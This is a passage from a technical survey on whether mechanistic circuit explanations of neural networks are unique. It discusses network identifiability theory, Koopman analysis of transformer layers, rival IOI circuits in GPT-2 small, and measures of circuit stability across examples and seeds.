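The experiments reveal the rows of $(I-G)^{-1}$ that belong to measured nodes. The problem is to recover $G$ from those rows.

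Suppose node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, and each of these feeds nodes 4 and 5. We measure only node 4. Adding 1 to node 2 raises node 4 by 2, so $G_{42} = 2$. Adding 1 to node 3 raises it by 3, so $G_{43} = 3$. Adding 1 to node 1 raises node 4 by 5, and this change is the sum of what arrives through node 2 and through node 3:

$$2\,G_{21} + 3\,G_{31} = 5.$$

One equation can't determine two gains. Both could be 1, or $G_{21}$ could be 2.5 and $G_{31}$ could be 0. The second solution changes the explanation as well as the numbers, because it means that node 1 does not influence node 3.

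Now we measure node 5 as well. Suppose the gains into it from nodes 2 and 3 are both 1, and adding 1 to node 1 raises node 5 by 2. Then $G_{21} + G_{31} = 2$.

| $(G_{21},\, G_{31})$ | Change at node 4 | Change at node 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 |

Only (1, 1) fits both measurements.

Hendrickx and colleagues prove that the gains of all the connections leaving a node are generically identifiable if and only if we can choose a path from each node it feeds to a measured node so that no two of the chosen paths share a node. With node 5 also measured, the paths 2 → 4 and 3 → 5 meet this condition. It failed when we measured only node 4 because both paths had to end there. Other paths, such as 2 → 5 and 3 → 4, may share nodes with the chosen ones, since the condition requires only one suitable set. The whole network is generically identifiable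 if the condition holds for every node.

This is because a node can pass on only one number's worth of information about an added signal. Identifying two unknown gains requires two numbers, which must reach the measured nodes without merging. If nodes 2 and 3 fed only a sixth node, and that node fed nodes 4 and 5, measuring both 4 and 5 would be no better than measuring one of them.

"Generically" matters because for some gains the second equation adds no information to the first. If the gains into node 5 were 4 and 6, each would be twice the corresponding gain into node 4. Node 5 would then rise by 10, and the second equation, $4G_{21} + 6G_{31} = 10$, would be the first one doubled, so the pair (2.5, 0) would fit again. One equation is a multiple of the other whenever $G_{42}G_{53} = G_{52}G_{43}$. Gains chosen at random would almost never satisfy this condition exactly, but they might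 nearly satisfy it, and then a small measurement error would cause a large error in the estimated gains.

The theory also shows that, in a network without loops, measuring a single node determines all the gains along a path to it only if the path's starting node has no other path to the measured node. A transformer's residual stream gives almost every component a direct route to the output as well as routes through later components. Perturbing whole components and recording only the logit difference is therefore like measuring only node 4.

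They also show that identifying the whole network requires measuring at least as many nodes as the largest number of connections leaving any one node. In GPT-2 small's graph, the input node feeds all 157 other nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output). The theorem assumes linear connections that carry single numbers, so it doesn't apply directly to a transformer. If it did, recovering every connection strength from these experiments would require measuring every node except the input.

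Identifying the gains is harder when the experimenter can excite only some of the nodes. Legat and Hendrickx (2020), in *Local Network Identifiability with Partial Excitation and Measurement*, point out that the number of excited nodes times the number of measured nodes must be at least the number of unknown gains. The five-node network has six gains. Exciting nodes 1, 2 and 3 while measuring nodes 4 and 5 gives six relations, the minimum, but exciting only node 1 gives two. They find an exact condition for local identifiability, which may still leave several separate solutions for the gains. At the time, they had found no network that was locally but not globally identifiable.

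### From networks of gains to circuits

To ask whether a circuit claim is structurally identifiable, we have to specify what we treat as the parameters, inputs and outputs.

| Ingredient | Drug model | Circuit claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses | All pairs of rates | Candidate subgraphs, or algorithms with their alignment maps |
| Permitted interventions | Giving a dose | Prompts, ablations and patches |
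| Recorded quantities | Amount in the blood | The logit difference, perhaps with some activations |
| Rivals that predict the same results | All pairs with the same sum | The claim's equivalence class |

The claim is identifiable if its equivalence class contains no rival. Changing any of the first three ingredients can change whether it is identifiable. The earlier networks P, S and M are an example. $B$ copies the input in P and M but copies $A$ in S, and the output is $A + B$ in P and S but $A + A \times B$ in M. Path patching separated S from M, but recording one more value also separates them.

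| Experiment at $x = 1$ | P | S | M | Still indistinguishable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention, record $A$, $B$ and $y$ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | P, S and M |
| Zero $A$, record $y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | S and M |
| Zero $A$, record $B$ and $y$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | None |

Zeroing $A$ changes $B$ only in S, so recording $B$ during this ablation distinguishes S from M, although the output alone does not.

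A richer intervention can also make up for a missing measurement. The five-node theorem assumes that experimenters add signals to nodes, but in a neural network they can also freeze a node, as path patching does. If we add 1 to node 1 while holding node 3 at its normal value, node 4 changes by $2G_{21}$. The change is 2 if the gains are (1, 1) and 5 if they are (2.5, 0), so measuring node 4 is enough. The disjoint-paths condition is therefore a useful warning about experiments that perturb whole components and record one output, but it does not limit what interpretability researchers can find out.

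### What differs when the weights are known

The analogy with control theory fails at its first premise, because a neural network has no unknown parameters to identify in the classical sense. A pharmacologist does not know $k_1$ and $k_2$ and cannot look them up, but a network's weights are in a file, and anyone who has the file can record every activation and calculate how each component responds to each of its inputs.

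The remaining ambiguity usually has a different source. Sometimes researchers recorded only the output, as in the second row of the table above. This is a limitation of the experiment, and recording the intermediate activations may remove it.

In other cases, several subgraphs satisfy the stated criterion. For example, if either node A or node B is enough to produce the output, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all satisfy it. The network is already fully known, so getting a single answer requires a more specific question.

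The interpretation may also be undetermined, because the researcher chooses the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues' theorem holds even with complete access to the network.

Because of this difference, interpretability researchers may need to respond to a failure of identifiability by making the claim more precise, where pharmacologists would usually take another measurement. Structural identifiability still applies to neural networks, because its definition requires only a set of hypotheses and a rule for what each one predicts, and circuit claims have both. People who can use a model only through a company's interface are also in the same position as pharmacologists, since they can't see its weights or activations.

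The theorems carry over less well than the definition, mainly because neural networks are nonlinear. One response is to approximate the network by a linear system near a particular input, as *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) does for small feedforward networks. It defines a neuron's controllability as the squared size of its response to a small change in the input, and its observability as the squared size of the output's response to a small change in the neuron. In a network with four hidden neurons, a small change in the input moves one neuron by 0.740 times as much and another by only 0.073 times.

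These numbers hold only near that input. Moon finds that neurons become harder to control when their activation functions saturate, or flatten out so that further changes in the input have little effect. The observability score also counts only direct effects on the output, so it is zero for every neuron in the first hidden layer, even those that influence the output through the second.

A linear approximation can miss a mechanism completely. Suppose the output is $A + B$ but can't exceed 1, and both nodes are at 1. A small change in either node has no effect, so both gains are zero and the approximation contains no route from the nodes to the output. Yet setting both nodes to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Finding this kind of redundancy requires larger changes, made to several nodes at once.

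### Treating depth as time

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) apply control theory to whole language models. They want a quantity that depends on the model and not on the method used to study it, and they look for one among the eigenvalues, which stay the same under a change of coordinates.

A forward pass has no clock, so they treat depth as time. At a fixed token position, the state $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. What the attention heads add to it is the input $u_\ell$, and the MLP block supplies the system's own dynamics:

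$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell + m(x_\ell + u_\ell).$$

The MLP function $m$ is nonlinear, so this system has no matrix $A$ whose eigenvalues one could calculate. The Koopman operator gets around this by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Take a system with two values that updates by the rule

$$p \to \tfrac{1}{2}p, \qquad q \to \tfrac{1}{3}q + p^2.$$

The square makes it nonlinear. But if we track $p^2$ as a third quantity, which updates by $p^2 \to \tfrac{1}{4}p^2$, all three updates are linear. The matrix for $(p, q, p^2)$ has eigenvalues 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

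For a transformer, Dhor and Chen choose a list of functions $\Psi$, called a dictionary, and fit matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell.$$

They fit these separately at each layer they study. Their main theorem is that the spectrum of $A$ (its eigenvalues) can be recovered from data, up to the order of the eigenvalues. With $M$ samples, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

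The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Invariance: applying a layer to any function in the dictionary gives a combination of functions in the dictionary. In the small example, $p$ and $q$ alone would fail, because the next value of $q$ depends on $p^2$.
- Persistent excitation: the attention heads' contributions vary in every direction.
- Spectral separation: the eigenvalues are all different. A further result shows that recovering the eigenvalues doesn't require this, although recovering the matching directions, or modes, does.

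The proof also requires the attention heads' contributions to be uncorrelated with the dictionary's functions of the state, as if they came from outside the system. But the heads compute these contributions from residual streams that include this one. In each of the three models tested, some combination of the contributions had a correlation of at least 0.82 with some combination of the dictionary's functions. Removing the part of the contributions predictable from those functions before fitting moved the eigenvalues by five to nine times the difference between eigenvalues fitted to two halves of the data. Dhor and Chen accept that the two procedures estimate different quantities and do not claim to know which is right.

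Real dictionaries also satisfy invariance only approximately, and more data does not reduce the resulting error. The spectrum therefore depends on the dictionary and the convention about attention as well as on the model. This is still an improvement on a result that changes with every run.

### Convergence on three models

Nobody knows the true spectrum of a trained language model, so Dhor and Chen split their samples into two halves, calculated the eigenvalues from each, and measured the largest difference after matching them up. If the difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, a graph of its logarithm against the logarithm of $M$ has a slope of −0.5. These are the slopes for a dictionary of 32 functions at a middle layer:

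| Model | Slope | Reduction in the difference with four times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | 50% |
| Predicted | −0.5 | 50% |

The two halves came closer together in all three models, but only Qwen matched the predicted rate, and only for the largest difference, which is the one the theorem covers. The slope for Qwen's median difference was −0.338. The slower models most likely had too few samples for the predicted rate to appear. The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Slopes tended to get closer to −0.5 as the sample size grew relative to what each case required, but the correlation was weak.

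Agreement between halves shows only that the estimate is repeatable. An unsuitable dictionary would distort both halves in the same way, so they could agree perfectly on the wrong eigenvalues. A comparison between models suggests that the dictionary matters. Three copies of Pythia-160M, trained identically except for their random starting weights, should have looked alike, but the test classified them as distinct in all nine comparisons, using the same kind of split-half difference as the margin of error. Dhor and Chen attribute this to fitting a separate dictionary to each copy.

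### Identifiable but not legible

A recoverable spectrum would be most useful if its modes corresponded to parts of a mechanism. Dhor and Chen tested for this correspondence on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. At layer 9, they removed the modes that contributed most to the logit difference and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most).

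| Directions removed | Logit difference lost with 8 directions | With 32 directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The modes carry some information that the task needs, but a standard method that does not rely on a theorem about depth dynamics found more influential directions. The modes also did not match the known groups of heads. Even with 96 of the 128 modes, their alignment with the Name Mover Heads' output directions was 0.260, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8.

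The selected modes weren't stable either. When Dhor and Chen repeated the analysis on new samples and took the 16 modes that mattered most for IOI, the overlap between the selected sets averaged only 0.290, where 1 would mean that they covered the same directions. The theorem guarantees that the full list of eigenvalues converges as the data grow, but this guarantee doesn't extend to subsets chosen for their effect on a task, such as circuits.

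They also prove that the modes and the principal components cannot all be the same directions unless the modes are perpendicular to one another. Principal components are always perpendicular, but modes need not be. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has modes along (1, 0) and (10, −1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. No pair of perpendicular directions could match both. One measure of how far a set of modes is from being perpendicular, the condition number, equals 1 when they are exactly perpendicular. In the three language models it ranged from 38 to 495.

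Dhor and Chen conclude that what is identifiable is not the same as what is legible, meaning understandable to people. The theorem supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the modes differ from the principal components, but principal components are not necessarily understandable either, and Dhor and Chen note that the difference does not make one set better than the other. The evidence that the modes are hard to interpret comes from the IOI experiments, which covered one task at one layer of one model. The comparison also depends on the question. When the task was to predict the residual stream at a later layer, the advantage of the principal components fell from 0.48 for the next layer to 0.12 for the layer nine layers later, where 0 means no advantage, though the modes never did better.

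Even without these results, the drug example shows that a quantity can be identifiable without answering the question at hand. The sum of the two rates is identifiable, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether the kidneys are working. Similarly, an eigenvalue of 0.5 means that some pattern in the residual stream halves from one layer to the next, but it doesn't identify the heads that wrote the pattern or what the pattern represents. Dhor and Chen suggest that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, may need separate tools for certifying a property of the model and for explaining it, and should make clear which tool supports which claim.

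## Searching for rival circuits

To test whether a circuit claim is identifiable, researchers can search for an incompatible circuit that meets the same criteria as the original, such as a faithfulness threshold under a given type of ablation. One such rival shows that the claim is not identifiable, because the criteria do not single out one circuit. A search that finds no rival proves uniqueness only if it covered every candidate.

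An exhaustive search is feasible for a very small network. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, and a laptop can check all 262,144 subsets of them. Exhaustive search is impossible for GPT-2 small, so when a search finds no rival circuit, the search method may have missed one.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues ran the exhaustive test on small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. They found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of one network trained on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

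The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron, and the gate depends on which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as true, but AND if the cut-off is 0.9.

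Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places where the network might implement it. More than one algorithm can compute XOR: a network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1). With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings from an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. A mapping is perfect if every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons.

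The explanation of the network was therefore ambiguous in four ways. Several circuits fitted its behaviour, one circuit could be interpreted in several ways, several algorithms aligned with the network, and the same algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks trained on more functions at once, plausibly because extra neurons provide spare routes and extra tasks use them up. Beyond logic gates, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

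These counts depend on lenient criteria. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a subnetwork that computed a random Boolean function of them would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching XOR on all four. The circuit criterion also compares only outputs, so it doesn't require a circuit to predict the effect of setting a single neuron or to break down in the same way as the full network. The 159 mappings met a stricter, causal criterion, but that criterion still depends on the final output after each intervention.

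The results refute the general claim that the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation, because one counterexample is enough. They don't show how many rival circuits to expect in a language model. Language models are much larger than these networks, which should increase the number, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. Chen and colleagues add that these circuits differ from the ones researchers extract from a transformer's residual stream. They regard the results as foundational evidence for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

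### Rival circuits for IOI

Since nobody can check every subgraph of GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues searched for rivals directly. They began with an existing method that trains a mask over the edges, rewarding masks that do the task with few edges and whose removal breaks the behaviour. After finding one subgraph, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

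Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph, $R$ is the set of edges in the first subgraph, and $p_e$ is the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. The penalty produced the two IOI subgraphs with 4.1% overlap. Each does the task with all edges outside it set to zero.

| | Subgraph 1 | Subgraph 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

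The subgraphs share 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. The penalty also matters, since two searches without it from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%.

The last row of the table is evidence against the model containing two independent mechanisms. Removing Subgraph 1 leaves 93% of Subgraph 2's edges in place, yet the model then chooses between the two names no better than chance. By contrast, in the small network where nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, $B$ still works after $A$ is removed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or some of the other edges interfere once Subgraph 1 is gone. Each subgraph is sufficient in isolation, but this doesn't mean that either could do the task inside the model if the other were removed.

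Other tasks gave similar results. Across nine benchmarks, including grammar tests and a Python documentation task, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 4.1% to 11.0%, and each was at least 91% accurate. The evidence from a second model, Pythia-160M, is weaker because its IOI subgraphs averaged only about 80% accuracy.

### A common core of three edges

Several rival circuits could still share a small core that performs the essential computation. Chen and colleagues ran their IOI search 20 times, and of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of the 20 subgraphs, only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges look like a core, because they were over 90% accurate by themselves and 20 random subgraphs of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Chen and colleagues instead take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core.

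They then reduced it to a chain of three edges that gets 86.7% of IOI sentences right. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which lowers the score of the right name.

The three edges probably solve IOI by counting names. The chain gives the head no information for its queries or keys, so the head can't attend selectively and probably averages over all positions equally. It then lowers the score of every name in the sentence, and "Mary" ends up with the higher score because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. If this is right, the chain is a real rival under the criterion of accuracy in isolation, but a poor account of the full model, where this head works against the right answer.

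Chen and colleagues tested whether the full model needs the chain by removing the chain's edges one at a time. Removing any one edge breaks the chain, but accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so these edges must also contribute to it through other routes.

They also repeated the search with all three edges forbidden. The search no longer found a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the usual mixture of IOI sentences. When they split the sentences by the order of the names, it found sparse, accurate subgraphs for each half, and they conclude that the core seems indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks. However, the split also makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A subgraph can therefore succeed without identifying which name is repeated, so these subgraphs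 may be rival circuits for a simpler task rather than for IOI.

### Why rivals should be common

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting non-uniqueness. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the outputs on the test prompts and that these amounts add up. If there are more subsets of edges than distinguishable totals, some subsets must have the same total.

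For example, 20 edges have 1,048,576 subsets. If a test records the logit difference on two prompts and can distinguish 100 values for each, there are 10,000 possible results, so at least 105 subsets must share a result. With four prompts there are 100 million possible results, which is more than the number of subsets, so subsets no longer have to share one. A coarse test therefore allows many rivals, and recording more outputs can reduce their number.

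But two subsets with the same total could be equally wrong, because the argument shows only that they agree with each other. To guarantee that they also agree with the full model, the theorem assumes that removing the other edges shifts every logit by less than half the right answer's lead. If the right answer leads by 3, each logit shifts by less than 1.5, so the answer can't change. The additive approximation is also doubtful here, because it describes small changes to the full model and these subgraphs omit about 96% of its edges.

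### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz made an exhaustive search possible in language models by restricting it to 12 neurons at a time. The test used 20 two-step riddles, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each riddle that a model answered correctly by a sufficient margin, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they have on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Such a patch "flips" the answer if the model then ranks Simba above Scar.

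A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, and Yavuz tested them all.

| Model | Riddles flipped by the full group | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Flipped riddles with two non-overlapping flipping subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

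Groups of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But the full group is rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped riddles it contains at least two separate subsets that each flip the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured as the final answer's logit minus the intermediate answer's. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles where this difference was below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was larger. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the typical difference varies between models.

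Arithmetic may also explain most of the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 1.8, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three non-overlapping sets of four. If the lead is 3.8, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The effects in the experiment were close to additive, so a confident answer could have fewer alternatives because it takes more neurons to overturn. In that case, the pattern wouldn't show that the model computes confident answers in a more unique way.

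The search was exhaustive only within each group. For nine of the confident riddles, every pair of flipping subsets shared a neuron, but another flipping subset could exist among the thousands of neurons outside the group. The experiment also tested ways to change an answer, which may differ from how the model normally produces it. Yavuz does not claim to have recovered complete circuits.

A separate experiment shows why the test for relevance has to come first. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two capitals and found 12 neurons whose removal lowered the right answer's lead by 27%. For 8 of the 10 questions, this group had non-overlapping subsets that each produced at least half of the full effect when removed. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The subsets were therefore alternative ways to remove a nearly constant signal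 and don't provide rival explanations of how the model selects the right capital.

### When two circuits count as the same

The number of rival circuits depends on the standard for treating two circuits as the same. In the network with two copying nodes, the circuits {A} and {B} are the same under some standards but different under others.

| Standard | Are {A} and {B} the same? |
| --- | --- |
| Same output on every input | Yes |
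| Same algorithm | Yes, both copy the input |
| Same components and edges | No |
| Same prediction when someone sets $A$ to 1 and the input is 0 | No |

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses the first standard. It calls circuits functionally equivalent if they implement the same mapping from inputs to outputs, and it counts such circuits in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but their circuits became more redundant. Many circuits may therefore describe the same pathway. Some of the 85 XOR circuits could be related in this way, with one containing another as {A, B} contains {A}.

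Comparing components instead of edges can also make circuits look more alike. The two IOI subgraphs share 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. Each subgraph contains around 70% of all nodes, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%, so the node overlap is only weak evidence that the two subgraphs use the same components through different connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' test of whether circuits can replace one another is more informative than either overlap, because it concerns what the circuits do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks a related question about whole models. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Checking every possible network is impossible, so the paper uses an approximation:

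1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing components outside its known circuit. The variant should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Check whether each model's internal representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. "Closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set of representations into the other more accurately.
3. Repeat this many times. If the models share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If their own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

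The researchers tested the score on 600 networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each of six known interpretations, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same interpretation scored high. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting interpretations and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore also captured broader similarity between algorithms.

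On IOI, the average score was 0.73 between GPT-2 models, 0.92 between Pythia models, and 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one consistent circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

The method could help researchers reuse an explanation of one model for another, but it can't easily decide between rival circuits in the same model. Its first step changes components outside the circuit, on the assumption that they are irrelevant. Someone who believes the circuit is {A} would change $B$, while someone who believes it is {B} would change $A$. They would generate different variants, so using the method requires first deciding which components are irrelevant, which is what they disagree about.

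### Testing the proposed remedies

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that training a network to be sparse does little to make its circuits unique. Penalties on large weights and pressure towards orthogonality correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit after training does not solve the problem either, because in IOI this favours the three-edge chain, which probably counts names.

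Rival circuits overlap more when the search requires a closer match to the full model's output. Chen and colleagues ran the method of Bhaskar and colleagues with two objectives. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the objective rewarded the right answer, and by 34.0% when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every token. On the Python documentation task, the lowest overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4%.

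Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter objective only makes the circuits look stable, because it keeps edges that affect the model's output in general but have little to do with the task. That may explain part of the increase, since the IOI circuits grew from an average of 320 edges to 499. But the looser objective also accepts circuits that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't, so some of the extra diversity may be spurious. Either way, a 34% overlap is far from uniqueness.

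Stricter causal tests can eliminate rival circuits that pass output tests. In the toy network from *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, changing the activations outside each subcircuit narrowed the candidates to one set of nodes, but more than one set of edges remained.

Changing the activations inside the subcircuits had left several candidates tied, and it is not obvious why changing the activations outside them ruled out more. One inside test, sufficiency, inserts a subcircuit's normal activations into a corrupted run. One outside test, independence, inserts corrupted activations everywhere outside the subcircuit in a normal run. Both combine a normal subcircuit with corrupted surroundings. The difference is probably that the sufficiency test supplies the subcircuit's activations directly, while the independence test makes the subcircuit compute them despite the corruption around it. This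 is harder, which would explain why fewer subcircuits passed.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss criteria based on causal abstraction. Requiring perfect interchange accuracy isn't strict enough, since they found 159 mappings that achieve it, and allowing unrestricted alignment maps would make the test even less strict.

They also suggest requiring several complementary criteria at once. Adding a criterion can never increase the number of candidates, but it may not reduce it to one. Chen and colleagues searched for fidelity, sparsity and completeness together and still found the two IOI subgraphs. Criteria can also conflict, so that no circuit meets all of them. In the network with two copying nodes, the smallest faithful circuits are {A} and {B}, but the behaviour fails only when both nodes are removed, which requires the circuit {A, B}.

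Combining criteria is most likely to help if the remaining rival circuits predict different results for each new criterion, since another score that every candidate passes rules none of them out. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 is useful because the rivals predict different results.

### Whether a circuit has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether interpretability needs unique explanations. The answer differs for prediction, manipulation and understanding.

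For prediction, rival circuits are harmless if they agree on the inputs that matter, but it is hard to know which inputs those are. A circuit that counts how often each name appears and one that tracks who is giving would agree on every standard IOI sentence. They could disagree on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary smiled and John gave a drink to", where both names appear twice. If the model's inputs will include such sentences, the choice between the circuits matters even for prediction.

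Uniqueness seems to matter least for manipulation when the aim is to produce an effect and not to remove every route to it. Someone who wants a model to answer "Simba" can use any of the subsets that Yavuz found, but needs the intervention to work in new cases. Across subsets, the effects on a riddle and on its rephrasings had rank correlations of about 0.98. On other riddles, the full group's typical effect was less than 0.2 times the original lead, down from between 1.5 and 1.9 times. A user could discover this limit by testing other riddles, without knowing whether the group was unique.

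The case for requiring a unique explanation is strongest when the goal is understanding. If one explanation is that a model tracks the giver and another is that it counts names, accepting both doesn't tell us how the model works. But some sciences accept several valid theories of the same thing. Physicists can describe a falling ball using Newton's forces or Lagrange's energies, and neither description has to be wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly regard a circuit as meaningful and causally relevant even though it is only one of many valid realisations.

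The comparison with physics works only for some rival circuits. Newton's and Lagrange's descriptions predict the same result for every experiment on the ball, so we can choose whichever is more convenient. {A} and {B} predict different results when someone sets $A$, so at most one of them can be a complete account of the network. Accepting both circuits as equally valid would mean stopping too early, because further experiments can improve our understanding.

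## Stability across inputs, models and analysis choices

Researchers can find rival circuits just by repeating an analysis with new prompts, a retrained model or different analysis settings. Reports of a "stable" circuit usually cover only one of these changes, and a circuit can be stable under one but not another.

| Sense of "stable" | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across examples | The individual prompt | Task, model and method |
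| Across samples | The set of prompts, redrawn or deliberately shifted | Model and method |
| Across models | The random starting weights or the training checkpoint | Task and method |
| Across methods | The ablation, metric, threshold or search algorithm | Task and model |

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two circuits share by the number of distinct items in either:

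$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Chen and colleagues' two IOI subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Together they have 1,158 + 1,289 − 96 = 2,351 distinct edges, so their index is 96/2,351 = 0.041.

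The index penalises differences in size. A circuit of 10 edges contained in a circuit of 100 scores 0.1, even though the two don't conflict. A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline for chance. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would score about 0.003, so 0.05 would be well above chance. But any two selections of 23 items from a pool of 26 share at least 20, so they score at least 20/26 = 0.77.

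### The same components in every example

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined stability across examples in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons.

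Consistency here is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. If accuracy on addition fell 60 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without another task's, the gap would be 1 point.

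| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific to their task, while the neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. Both results held when Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation. One exception was IOI, where ablating the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

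Some of the consistency follows from the size of the circuits. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits' components were MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit contains about 23 components (the top 10% of 234). Circuits drawn almost entirely from the same 26 blocks have to overlap heavily, whatever the task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these components do general-purpose work that any task needs. This overlap is compatible with the claim that the components help produce IOI behaviour, but we can learn little from the circuit about what distinguishes IOI from addition. Li and Subramani add that models may generalise by sharing components, in which case the lack of specificity is a property of the model rather than a fault in the search.

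### New samples and shifted inputs

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar contrast between components and neurons across circuit searches with five random seeds. In ESM-3, a protein language model, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four (83%), compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons (36%).

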